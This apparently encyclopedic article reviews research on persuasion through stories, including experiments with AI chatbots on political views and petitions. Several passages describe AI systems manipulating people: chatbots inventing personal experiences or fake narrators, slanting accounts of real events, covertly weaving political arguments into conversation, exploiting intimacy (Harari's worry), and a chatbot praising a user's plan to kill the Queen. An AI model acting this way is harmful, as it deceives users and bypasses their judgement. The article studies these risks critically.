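# Persuasion by AI systems through stories, and its effects on voting and consumer choice

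## What persuasion by story is and how it is measured

Narrative persuasion occurs when a story changes a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Political campaigns, advertisers and health agencies rely on it. Since the early 2020s, they have been able to generate stories with language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text in response to instructions. Chatbots run on language models, so they can also tell one person a story and then discuss it with them. Researchers do not yet know whether this gives anyone new power over how people vote and what they buy. Much of the strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations built on arguments and facts, and those results may not hold for stories.

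### One message in two forms

Suppose a town is about to vote on running its last bus at midnight instead of eight. A leaflet in favour could read:

> The town should run the number 4 bus until midnight. About 1,200 residents finish work after the last bus leaves at eight. The later service would cost each household about $15 a year, less than a taxi ride.

It could also read:

> Rosa finishes work at the hospital laundry at ten. The last bus leaves at eight, so she walks home along the river road. One night in November, a van passes close enough to knock the bag off her shoulder. After that, her daughter waits up at the window. In March the council tries out a late bus. Rosa now gets home by half past ten, and her daughter no longer waits up.

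The leaflet with the figures is an argument, which *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* describes as claims and supporting evidence linked by logic. The text about Rosa is a story, or narrative: an account of connected events that happen to characters over time. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) draws on several earlier definitions and settles on three features: causality, time and character. Rosa's story has all three, since the missing bus causes the walk, the events run from November to March, and Rosa is the character. The story never states how anyone should vote, but leaves the reader to draw that conclusion.

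A statistic is a number that summarises many cases, like the 1,200 late workers. An anecdote is a short account of a single case that someone offers as true and as evidence of something wider. A neighbour who describes a real Rosa's walk at a council meeting is telling an anecdote. If a campaign writer made her up, the story is fiction. Neither version shows how many residents are in her position. *Narratives or not?*, a study of vaccine promotion, counts anecdotes and testimonials among the forms that narrative takes in health communication.

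*Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) compares two versions of a man's advice to a colleague about a bank. In one, he cites its interest rate and the 80% of customers who say they are satisfied. In the other, he tells of a friend whose banker explained several loans and saved him thousands of dollars. Both versions end with the same recommendation to invest. Listeners thought the speaker more competent when he used the figures and warmer when he told the story. Clark and colleagues did not test whether either version changed anyone's mind about the bank.

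### Four ways an AI system can be involved

The simplest role for an AI system in the bus campaign is to write stories. Campaign staff ask a language model for a story about a late-shift worker, choose a draft and print it, and they are responsible for what it says. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI-written stories on civic questions. People who read stories focused mainly on experience reported more respect and trust toward people with other perspectives than those who read stories focused mainly on opinion.

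A chatbot can also tell the story in conversation. It can change Rosa's job to match the listener's, reply to the objection that taxis are available, and then continue the story. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for political positions with 76,977 British adults, using one of eight strategies in each conversation. One strategy was storytelling, defined as "sharing personal experiences and building compelling narratives". A language model has no commute or family, so any personal experience it reports as its own is made up.

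A more extreme form of this is to invent the narrator. For example, an account under the name of Rosa, who does not exist, posts on the town's message board that she walked home in the dark again last night. The wording may be the same as on the leaflet, but readers now take it for testimony and may give it as much weight as they would a neighbour's.

Finally, an AI system can give a slanted account of real events. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot how last year's trial of the late bus went, and the answer describes a grateful nurse but omits the nights when the bus ran empty. The answer is slanted even though every sentence in it may be true. People also slant stories by choosing what to include. Freeman and colleagues cite a review of patient stories in published guides to medical decisions, which found that 70% of the 30 stories portrayed only satisfaction.

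### Harari's conjecture

The best-known statement of the worry is an essay that the historian Yuval Noah Harari published in The Economist in April 2023. *Yuval Noah Harari Argues that AI Has Hacked the Operating System of Human Civilisation* had the subtitle "Storytelling computers will change the course of human history". Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Harari asked readers to picture the 2024 American presidential race with tools that could "mass-produce political content, fake-news stories and scriptures for new cults". In another quoted passage, he wrote that an AI system with a command of language could become someone's confidant or partner, and he feared that it would then exploit that bond to change the person's beliefs.

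Harari returned to the theme in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (The New York Times, September 2024), which describes algorithms competing to fake intimacy with people. He writes that others could use this intimacy "to persuade us to vote for politicians, buy products or adopt certain beliefs".

Harari explains the theory of history behind this in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. He argues that large numbers of strangers cooperate because they believe the same stories. He says fiction is easier to produce than truth is to establish, and can be as simple and pleasing as its author likes. On that view, a machine that produces stories influences the shared beliefs that hold states, churches and markets together.

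The essays support this with cases such as that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a chatbot girlfriend, which praised the plan. Harari concedes that Chail came up with the idea himself and apparently had mental difficulties beforehand. Nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot, so we cannot tell from this case how much difference it made.

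A reader commenting under the Econlib article objected that political content was never in short supply: "Attention is scarce, not text." If that is right, a story could strongly persuade those who read it and still change little, because few people read it. Harari's claim is best treated as a conjecture with parts that researchers can test separately: whether stories told by machines persuade people, whether conversation or closeness adds to the effect, and whether any change lasts long enough to affect how people vote or what they buy.

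The word "hacked" in the title also suggests something worse than persuasion. A working distinction is that persuasion leaves people able to judge what they are told, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their judgement. Philosophers dispute exactly where the line is. An experiment can measure how much opinions changed without showing whether persuasion or manipulation changed them.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

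To measure a story's effect, a researcher has to know what the same people would have thought without it. A randomised experiment estimates this by randomly assigning each participant either to read the story or to join a control group, which reads something unrelated or nothing. With enough people, the two groups start out similar in age, politics and everything else. The persuasive effect is the average outcome in the story group minus the average in the control group.

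de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024), in *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, show what can go wrong without the coin toss. They wrote two short stories set in a bleak Dutch future, and readers put 18% more real money into a shared fund for a nuclear plant than people who had read no story. But they recruited one comparison group before the story readers and another afterwards, and between the last two rounds the Dutch government approved new nuclear plants. The later group was their check against such shifts in opinion. Random assignment within a single round would have made the check unnecessary.

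The measured effect of a story also depends on what the control group reads. If that group reads an unrelated text, the measured effect of Rosa's story includes the effect of every fact in it, such as the last bus leaving at eight. To isolate the effect of the story form, the comparison text has to contain the same facts. Freeman and colleagues did this with 1,309 people and a fictional drug, describing its benefits and risks either in bullet points or as a journalist's search for answers. They had designed the story to be neutral. Its readers did not rate it as more persuasive than the list, but they were more opposed to licensing the drug. The researchers suspect that small differences in wording made the risks stand out. So even careful matching can fail, and readers' impressions of whether a text swayed them are a poor measure of whether it did.

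Suppose 2,000 residents take part in a study of the bus vote. Half read about Rosa and half read a text about gardening. All of them then rate their support for the late bus from 0 to 100 and say how they intend to vote. Suppose the researchers can also see every ballot.

| Outcome | Control group | Story group | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support, 0 to 100 | 50 | 54 | 4 points, or 0.20 standard deviations |
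| Say they will vote yes | 400 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 | 6 percentage points |
| Vote yes | 300 of 1,000 | 310 of 1,000 | 1 percentage point |

A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 20 points here, a 4-point effect on support is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Percentage points are the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points, but it is also a 15% increase in the number of yes answers, and a headline that reports only the 15% can make the change seem larger.

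The data are consistent with a true effect of about 2 to 10 percentage points on stated votes and about −3 to +5 points on votes cast, a range that includes no effect. The researchers would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point. This is partly why many experiments measure only stated opinions.

The unit used to report an effect can change how large it seems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue openly, in a single conversation, against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. This tested arguments, not stories. They report the effect as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale and as 21 percentage points in a hypothetical referendum. They calculated the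 last figure from a survey question, counting support as a yes vote and both neutral and opposed answers as no. An average shift of half a point is enough to move many people from "neutral" to "support", and this method counts each of them as a new yes vote.

### Opinions, intentions and acts

A stated opinion takes no effort to change. An intention is a statement about one's own future behaviour, and an act takes time, money or a trip to the polling station. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports petition experiments that measure the three separately. After a conversation with a chatbot, participants rated their support for a real petition and said whether they wanted to sign it. Those who wanted to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and click to sign. Only people who completed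 every step counted as having signed.

In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points and support for it by 0.15 standard deviations. But across 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers found no significant correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. With so few versions, they could have missed a weak correlation, but the result is reason enough not to infer behaviour from opinion scores. The conversations used several persuasion strategies, none of which was storytelling as such.

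Feelings predict behavior even less reliably. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated story in the form of a letter from 2050, written as if by a stranger or by the parent's own child. The letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on how many parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both of the futures they were offered, 659 with the report and 515 and 480 with the two kinds of letter. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, so the result is weaker than the sample size suggests.

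Money is fairly easy to observe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) records both the share of people who donate and the average gift among those who do, since a message can affect one without the other. Votes are harder to observe because the ballot is secret. Researchers can sometimes check public records to see whether a person voted, but they depend on people's own reports of how they voted.

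Most of these experiments also paid people to read or chat, so they don't show what happens when attention is scarce. Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment. For eight weeks, they had a chatbot work its case on basic income into people's ordinary conversations wherever it fitted. Among everyone assigned to that chatbot, opinions moved by an average of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. That average includes the 40% of users with whom the subject never came up. Assignment raised the share of people who met the chatbot's case at least once by 51 percentage points, and dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those it reached. This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, perhaps because the passages on basic income came to a median of 54 words in an ordinary conversation, against 212 in the open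 one.

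## How a story changes what a person believes

The leading theory of narrative persuasion assumes that a story takes up nearly all of a reader's attention. According to the theory, people who read the leaflet about Rosa picture the dark river road and the van, and for a minute or two they think of little else. They start to share her wish to get home safely, and it doesn't occur to them to ask why she can't take a taxi. Afterward, they value a late bus more than they did before, and they may still do so weeks later. Psychologists have tested each of these steps with stories by human authors, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

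### Absorption, characters and objections

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared readers to travellers who leave their own world, lose sight of parts of it and come back somewhat changed. Green and Brock built a theory of persuasion on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They define transportation as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling centre on the events of a story, and they suggest three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may raise fewer objections. Vividly imagined events may affect them much as real experience would. They may also grow attached to the characters, so that what the characters go through or believe influences readers more.

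Readers stay more connected to their own world than the comparison suggests. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the later research, describes a study in which people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers' memories often support the story. A resident who once missed the last bus will easily believe Rosa's story, but someone who has walked the river road for years without trouble may start to read critically, which breaks the absorption.

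Few studies have isolated the role of imagery. In one, people who had practised imagining sights, sounds and smells became more absorbed in a story and behaved more helpfully afterwards than people who read it as they would for leisure.

Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals while following the story. It often accompanies transportation, but readers can be gripped by a crime novel without sharing any character's aims. Green and Appel cite an experiment with a story about two people who disagree over demonstrations on an Israeli campus. Readers became more moderate if they identified with the character they had disagreed with beforehand, and more extreme if they identified with the one on their own side. Another study tested stories promoting COVID-19 vaccination to African Americans, and found that a narrator who began as a sceptic and changed her mind persuaded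 people more than one who had favoured the vaccine all along.

In the last step before belief, people counterargue less, meaning they object less in their minds as they take in a message. A 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages, even when their purpose was obvious. Resistance included counterarguing, anger and a sense of being pushed. Readers still use some judgment, though. They may argue with a character while going along with the story, and they become less absorbed if they find it corny.

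### The killing in the mall

Green and Brock took their main story from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall, where she has gone with her college-age sister, Joan. Nuland was writing about what happens to the body in dying and did not argue for any view about crime or psychiatric care, so readers who took away such a view inferred it from the events.

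To measure transportation, they wrote a questionnaire of 15 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals range from 15 to 105. Eleven statements are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and some of these are reverse-scored, such as one about a wandering mind. The other four ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters. To check the questionnaire, they rewrote the story so that nobody dies and a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Among 38 students, the average score was 73.9 for the original story and 62.3 for the rewritten one.

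The belief questions covered four topics. Students estimated how often people die in stabbings in the United States and in Ohio malls. They said whether psychiatric patients needed supervision and should be free to leave their institutions during the day. They also judged whether people generally get what they deserve and whether crime pays.

In four experiments, the last with a different story, Green and Brock varied what they told students about where a story came from and how to read it.

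| Experiment | Readers | What the researchers varied | Effect on transportation | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Label: newspaper report or fiction | None found | None found |
| 2 | 69 | Label, and instructions: imagine being Joan, read attentively, or look for difficult words | Instructions: weak and uncertain. Label: none found | None found |
| 3 | 274 | Label: newspaper report, fiction or a doctor's dream. Instructions: imagine being the sibling, or read attentively | None found | None found |
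| 4 | 165 | Label: history or fiction. Instructions: read attentively, or look for difficult words | Instructions: yes. Label: none found | Instructions: yes. Label: none found |

The best-known finding from the mall story is a correlation, so it is not in the table. In each of the first three experiments, Green and Brock divided the students into a more absorbed half and a less absorbed half and compared their beliefs. In the first, the more absorbed half scored 11.4 on the stabbing questions and the other half 10.3, on a scale from 2 to 16. On restricting psychiatric patients, the more absorbed half scored 96 out of 120 and the other half 87, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. With the three experiments combined, the more absorbed students held beliefs closer to the story's on all four topics. But Green and Brock had not assigned the students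 to be more or less absorbed, so something else about the students could explain both their absorption and their beliefs.

The evidence on objections has the same weakness. At the end of the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled whatever seemed false. The more absorbed half drew about 4 circles each and the less absorbed half about 10.5. Absorption may have suppressed doubt, or students who found the story implausible may have been less absorbed for that reason. The task also recorded doubts on a second look, which may differ from those that arise during reading. When students in the first experiment listed the thoughts they had while reading, they wrote comments like "Horrifying", which neither support nor dispute any claim about psychiatric patients.

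Only the fourth experiment clearly changed how absorbed people were. Its story, "Two Were Left", is about a hungry boy and his dog adrift on the ice. Each could kill the other for food, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story attentively, while others searched it for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader (about nine years old). Searching for words lowered transportation from 63.8 to 59.0. It also lowered agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50, but this comparison is less reliable because most of them had answered the questions at the end of an unrelated study.

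Labelling a story as fiction may not make readers discount it. In the first experiment, about a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction, so it was a weak test of the label. In the fourth, students had to state the label before they began reading, and nearly all remembered it. Even so, those who thought the boy and the dog were fictional ended up with much the same beliefs as those who thought they were real. With 165 readers, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but there was no sign of a large one.

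### Does absorption cause the change?

People who already think malls are dangerous may find a story about a killing in a mall more gripping. If so, belief would produce absorption, and the correlations would not be evidence of persuasion. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. The more absorbed students also changed their views more on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the sample was small, and a third factor, such as a tendency to react strongly to everything, could still explain both the absorption and the change in views. Perceived realism could be another such factor. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man's return to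 his college fraternity for a reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it.

The fourth experiment is better evidence, because the researchers assigned each person a way of reading. Its weakness is that the people searching for hard words differed in more than absorption. They also made more mistakes about the plot, though still fewer than one each on average, and mentioned fewer story elements when they listed their thoughts. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for the mistakes, but it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts instead. Some of the difference may therefore be because the searchers followed the story less well.

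In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) had 77 people read or watch scenes from Disney tales with either determined heroines, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Cinderella. Among those who were strongly transported, belief in their own ability to cope shifted towards the heroine's example. In a second experiment, the researchers varied absorption without giving people another task, by showing them a good or a bad review before the story. The reviews affected people's belief in their control over their own lives through the transportation and identification they reported. Because the reviews changed both, we cannot tell which of the two mattered. Isberner and colleagues also list earlier experiments in which the attempt to change absorption failed, or succeeded without changing beliefs.

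Even if absorption in a story, known as transportation, does cause persuasion, it may be a minor cause. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures. Stories had a small advantage immediately afterwards. In about half of the experiments, Oschatz and Marker could estimate how much of that advantage came through transportation, and they found 0.01 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the total. They detected no contribution at later measurements. The estimate is rough because few studies had measured transportation, and a questionnaire filled in after reading may capture the experience poorly. Transportation probably contributes to persuasion, but there is little evidence that it is the main reason why stories persuade more than other messages.

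### Three models of how stories persuade

Until around 2000, most persuasion research used models designed for arguments. In the best known, the elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, and the resulting change tends to last. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation, and the effect soon fades. This model fits the leaflet with the bus figures fairly well, but Rosa's story presents no arguments to weigh, and few people read stories to assess claims.

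Green and Brock set out their transportation-imagery model in full in 2002. It centres on absorption in a story and treats the images the story evokes as an important driver of belief change. In the same year, Michael Slater and Donna Rouner published the extended elaboration likelihood model, which adapts the original model to entertainment that carries a message. Their version focuses on how involved people are in the story rather than how much they have at stake in the topic. As Ines Adornetti explains in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, it also gives a separate and crucial role to identification, in which the audience sees events through a character's eyes and takes on that character's way of thinking.

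Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) starts from people's reasons for rejecting a message. One is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. Oschatz and Marker write that involvement is supposed to reduce reactance because viewers caught up in a plot do not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, so they feel no pressure. Viewers who feel connected to a character are also supposed to trust that character and be more willing to accept a message at odds with their own views.

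A campaign writer would revise the story differently under each model. Under the first, the writer should make the river road more vivid. Under the second, it may help more to give Rosa goals that readers will adopt. Under the third, the right change depends on why a voter resists. A voter who dislikes being told what to do needs a story that does not feel like campaigning, and one who distrusts the council needs a character they can trust.

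Experiments have rarely tested these predictions against each other. All three models predict less counterarguing, so finding less of it supports them equally. In the 2020 meta-analysis of resistance, stories met less resistance even when their purpose was plain, so they cannot work only by hiding it.

### False facts from fiction

Stories can also change beliefs that have nothing to do with their plots. In 1991 Gerrig and Deborah Prentice published experiments with "The Kidnapping", a story in which a student's abduction turns out to be a prank. The characters make claims about the world, some of them false, such as that mental illness is contagious or that brushing is bad for the teeth. Readers who had seen the false version of a claim were later slower to judge correctly whether it was true. In later experiments, readers also agreed more with the false claims.

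One of those later studies found the effect only when the story was set at a university other than the reader's own, perhaps because readers were more critical of a setting they knew. Wheeler, Green and Brock ran three exact replications of its experiments for *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Each time, readers became more inclined to accept what the characters had said, but the setting made no difference.

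Stories can still influence people who are warned that they may contain errors or who later learn that they are false. Green and Appel describe a study in which researchers warned readers that some of the information in a story might be wrong. Readers still repeated errors in a later test, such as a character's claim that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. In another study, people learned after reading a story that it was false, either because the author had lied or because of a publishing mistake. They thought badly of the lying author, but their attitudes stayed closer to the story than those of people who had not read it.

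The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people at first accept whatever they understand, and that disbelieving it takes further effort. A common explanation for how stories change beliefs is that absorbed readers are less likely to make that effort. But when Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this in 2015, they found that transportation, or absorption in a story, was unrelated to how many false facts people picked up. People also gave more wrong answers after reading false facts in lists than in stories. Stories are therefore not needed for this kind of error, and may even reduce it.

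People also don't adopt every belief they encounter in fiction. Adornetti discusses two experiments with an episode of *The X-Files* in which the heroes discover a global conspiracy. People who answered questions after watching it endorsed conspiracy theories no more than people who answered beforehand. Adornetti objects that the researchers had not measured anyone's earlier beliefs, so the two groups may have differed from the start. That criticism is fair, but the experiments still don't show that the episode persuaded viewers.

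### What happens after a delay

Most persuasive messages lose their effect with time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether the effect of fiction grows instead. They gave 58 people a German version of "The Kidnapping" containing eight true and eight false statements. One statement, for example, was that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs or, in its false form, that it weakens them. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of each group answered questions straight away and half about two weeks later.

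Readers who answered right after reading the story held the beliefs it contradicted less firmly than the comparison group did, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale. Among readers who answered two weeks later, the gap was 0.61 points. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. The proposed explanation is that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction, and later remember the claim but forget its source.

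The growth is less certain than the title suggests. The widening gap between true and false statements was statistically significant, but part of it came from slightly stronger agreement with the true ones. For the false statements alone, the increase was 0.27 points. With 29 readers at each time, the margin of error is about 0.36, so the increase could be chance. Still, the effect of the false statements had not worn off after two weeks.

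The explanation requires readers to be more sceptical of fiction at first, but Green and Brock found no such scepticism in readers who answered right after the story. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test whether knowing the story was fiction had made their readers discount it. They suggest reminding readers of the source when they answer, which should remove the increase if the explanation is right.

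Research on other kinds of message also gives reason for caution. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, call the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". They produced it reliably over a series of experiments, but under specific conditions. One was that people noted the important arguments in the message, which readers absorbed in a story are unlikely to do.

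The broader evidence suggests that stories stay more persuasive than other messages for a while, but that their advantage does not grow. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 experiments with delays of one to 180 days and found that the average advantage of stories was about the same after the delay as before it. They also found that the advantage shrank by about 0.002 standard deviations with each day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over a month the decline would be 0.06, roughly a third of the advantage. Stories had no clear advantage in changing beliefs, as distinct from attitudes and intentions, either before or after the delay.

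### The rival account: information and examples

A simpler explanation for much of this is that people learn things from stories. Someone who reads about Katie learns that a psychiatric patient allowed out could kill a child. Changing one's mind in response can be reasonable, and the communication scholar Walter Fisher held that people treat stories as reasons.

Exemplification theory, which the media researcher Dolf Zillmann developed, holds that people judge how common something is partly by the cases they can remember. Vivid cases are easier to remember than rates, so a single case can mislead. Appel and Richter cite an experiment on carjacking that compared accurate figures with descriptions of individual incidents. The descriptions distorted people's picture of the crime more after a week than they had immediately. If the theory is right, a story's effect can last or even grow without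 the reader being absorbed in it, because people remember the example after they have forgotten the figures.

Green and Brock's fourth experiment is evidence against a purely informational account, because both groups were given the same text and the way they read it still made a difference. However, the searchers may have taken in less of it. The results for the labels are harder for an informational account to explain. An invented boy is no evidence about how loyal real people are, yet readers responded to him much as they did to a supposedly historical one. This is a bigger problem for the view that readers weigh stories as evidence than for exemplification theory, because a made-up example can come to mind as easily as a real one.

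The form of a story can also affect beliefs without transportation. Michael Dahlstrom compared statements that change what happens next in a story with statements that don't. Readers were more likely to believe the first kind, even two weeks later, and their level of transportation made no difference. Green and Appel suggest that transportation matters more for beliefs implied by the events of a story than for claims its characters state. That would explain why transportation is correlated with beliefs about safety in malls but not with errors about the capital of Russia, though they call for more research on the distinction.

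The choice between the two bus leaflets may depend on how strong the facts are. Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker found in 2020 that people process arguments less thoroughly when a story contains them. This helped weak facts, because readers were less likely to notice the weakness, but strong facts tended to persuade better on their own.

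## How strongly stories persuade

People who read Rosa's story would probably become a little keener on the late bus than people who read nothing. Dozens of experiments with stories by human authors suggest this. A campaign that has already decided to print something would find it more useful to know whether her story would persuade readers more than the leaflet with the figures. Far fewer experiments have tested this, and the average advantage they found for stories is small and uncertain.

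### A story against no message

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies that compared people who received a story with people who received no message or an unrelated one. The results are correlations, where 0 means the story made no difference. The average was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people), 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies), 0.17 for intentions (28 studies) and 0.23 for behaviour, but only five studies with 978 people measured behaviour.

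A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. In the bus example, where the standard deviation was 20 points, average support would rise from 50 to about 57. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who read the story would be the more supportive of the two about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

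The results varied a lot around these averages. Some earlier studies found no effect, and in others people moved away from the view the story favoured (Braddock, Schumann and colleagues, 2022, *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness*). Neither the medium nor the research design explained the differences, and Braddock and Dillard suspected that an unidentified factor made stories work better in some studies than in others.

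*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers newer experiments with films, television, radio dramas and podcasts. Across 63 comparisons of a story with either no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.33. The effect on behaviour was 0.21, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true effect could be close to zero. Stories had little detectable effect on what people thought others did or approved of.

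One coding rule that Rahmani and colleagues used probably raises their average effect. When it was unclear which way a story should move people, they recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction, so even a chance difference counted as persuasion.

The setting also seems to matter. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories and 0.11 in field experiments. The field figure is the better guide for planning a campaign, because people in those experiments encountered the story in conditions closer to ordinary life. Its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.30, so the true effect could be zero. Laboratory and field studies also tended to use different stories and topics, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But Rahmani and colleagues cite work by Wilke, Green and Tan, who found that the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like settings than in the field.

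Effects averaged 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured after more than a day. These averages come from different studies, but almost all studies that measured the same people at both times also found that the effect declined.

### A story against facts

Two reviews comparing stories with other kinds of message found nearly the same effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. If we again pick one person from each group, the one who received the story would be more persuaded about 54 times in 100. Oschatz and Marker, whose 14 experiments also mostly concerned health, found an immediate advantage of 0.14 standard deviations.

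A story and a brochure can also differ in content, so Rahmani and colleagues ran a second analysis of only the experiments in which both messages contained equivalent information. They found only 14 such comparisons.

| Review | What the comparison group received | Evidence | Average advantage of the story, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, beliefs only | No message or an unrelated one | 37 studies | 0.35 |
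| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 63 comparisons | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) |
| Shen and colleagues | A health message without a story | 25 studies | 0.13 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A message without a story | 14 studies | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Equivalent information without a story | 14 comparisons | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The figures without ranges are conversions from correlations.*

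The interval in the last row is so wide that the data are consistent with a large advantage for stories over plain information, no advantage, or a small disadvantage. The estimate almost equals the effect of a story against no message, which, taken literally, would mean that plain information barely persuades anyone. An advantage of 0.1 or 0.2 is a reasonable guess for now, but the true figure could be zero.

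The effect of a new story is also hard to predict from the average. In the experiments that Oschatz and Marker pooled, nearly two-thirds of the variation in the immediate results was beyond what chance would produce. For printed health messages, the average advantage of stories corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, but a new comparison could plausibly come out as low as −0.13, which would favor the version without a story by about twice as much.

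Studies disagree about how well stories persuade in print. Shen and colleagues found a significant advantage for stories in audio and video but not in print. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage in print (0.23) than in audio and video (0.08), though that difference could be due to chance. These findings give no good basis for preferring one medium.

Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) compared stories with statistics, a narrower comparison than with brochures or lectures. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, they found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more on intentions. They explain this by a match between message and outcome, in which statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions are closer to feeling. Oschatz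 and Marker also found that stories had more influence on intentions and no advantage on beliefs, but they found that stories had more influence on attitudes too. The results may differ because the stories were compared with different things, since a brochure can contain much more than statistics.

A campaign can use both a story and numbers. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) cites several experiments in which a message combining the two persuaded more than either alone. The bus leaflet could describe Rosa's walk home and then give the number of residents who finish work after eight.

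### Personal stories at the door

The best-known political evidence comes from conversations between people. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) report three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven US locations about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people.

In the first experiment, some canvassers used only arguments about immigration. Others made the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

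An effect of 0.08 is small, equivalent to less than two points on the bus scale. But it was found among voters at home, on a divisive subject, and it lasted four months, which few forms of persuasion do. The design does not isolate the effect of the story, because voters also told their own stories and had someone listen to them. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later compared several ways of using stories. The results favoured "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

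### A million comments on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters who change their minds reply to the comment that persuaded them with a delta symbol and usually an explanation. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses these symbols to test whether comments that resemble stories change minds more often.

Seven students judged which of 620 posts and comments contained a story. They often disagreed, so the researchers trained a model to estimate how strongly a comment would strike such judges as a story. They then used it to score 963,253 comments from threads started between January 2013 and August 2015. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta, after adjustment for comment length and for differences between commenters and between posters.

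Deltas are rare. Posters awarded 11,643 of them for about a million comments, or roughly 11 per thousand. Odds 57% higher than that would mean about 18 per thousand.

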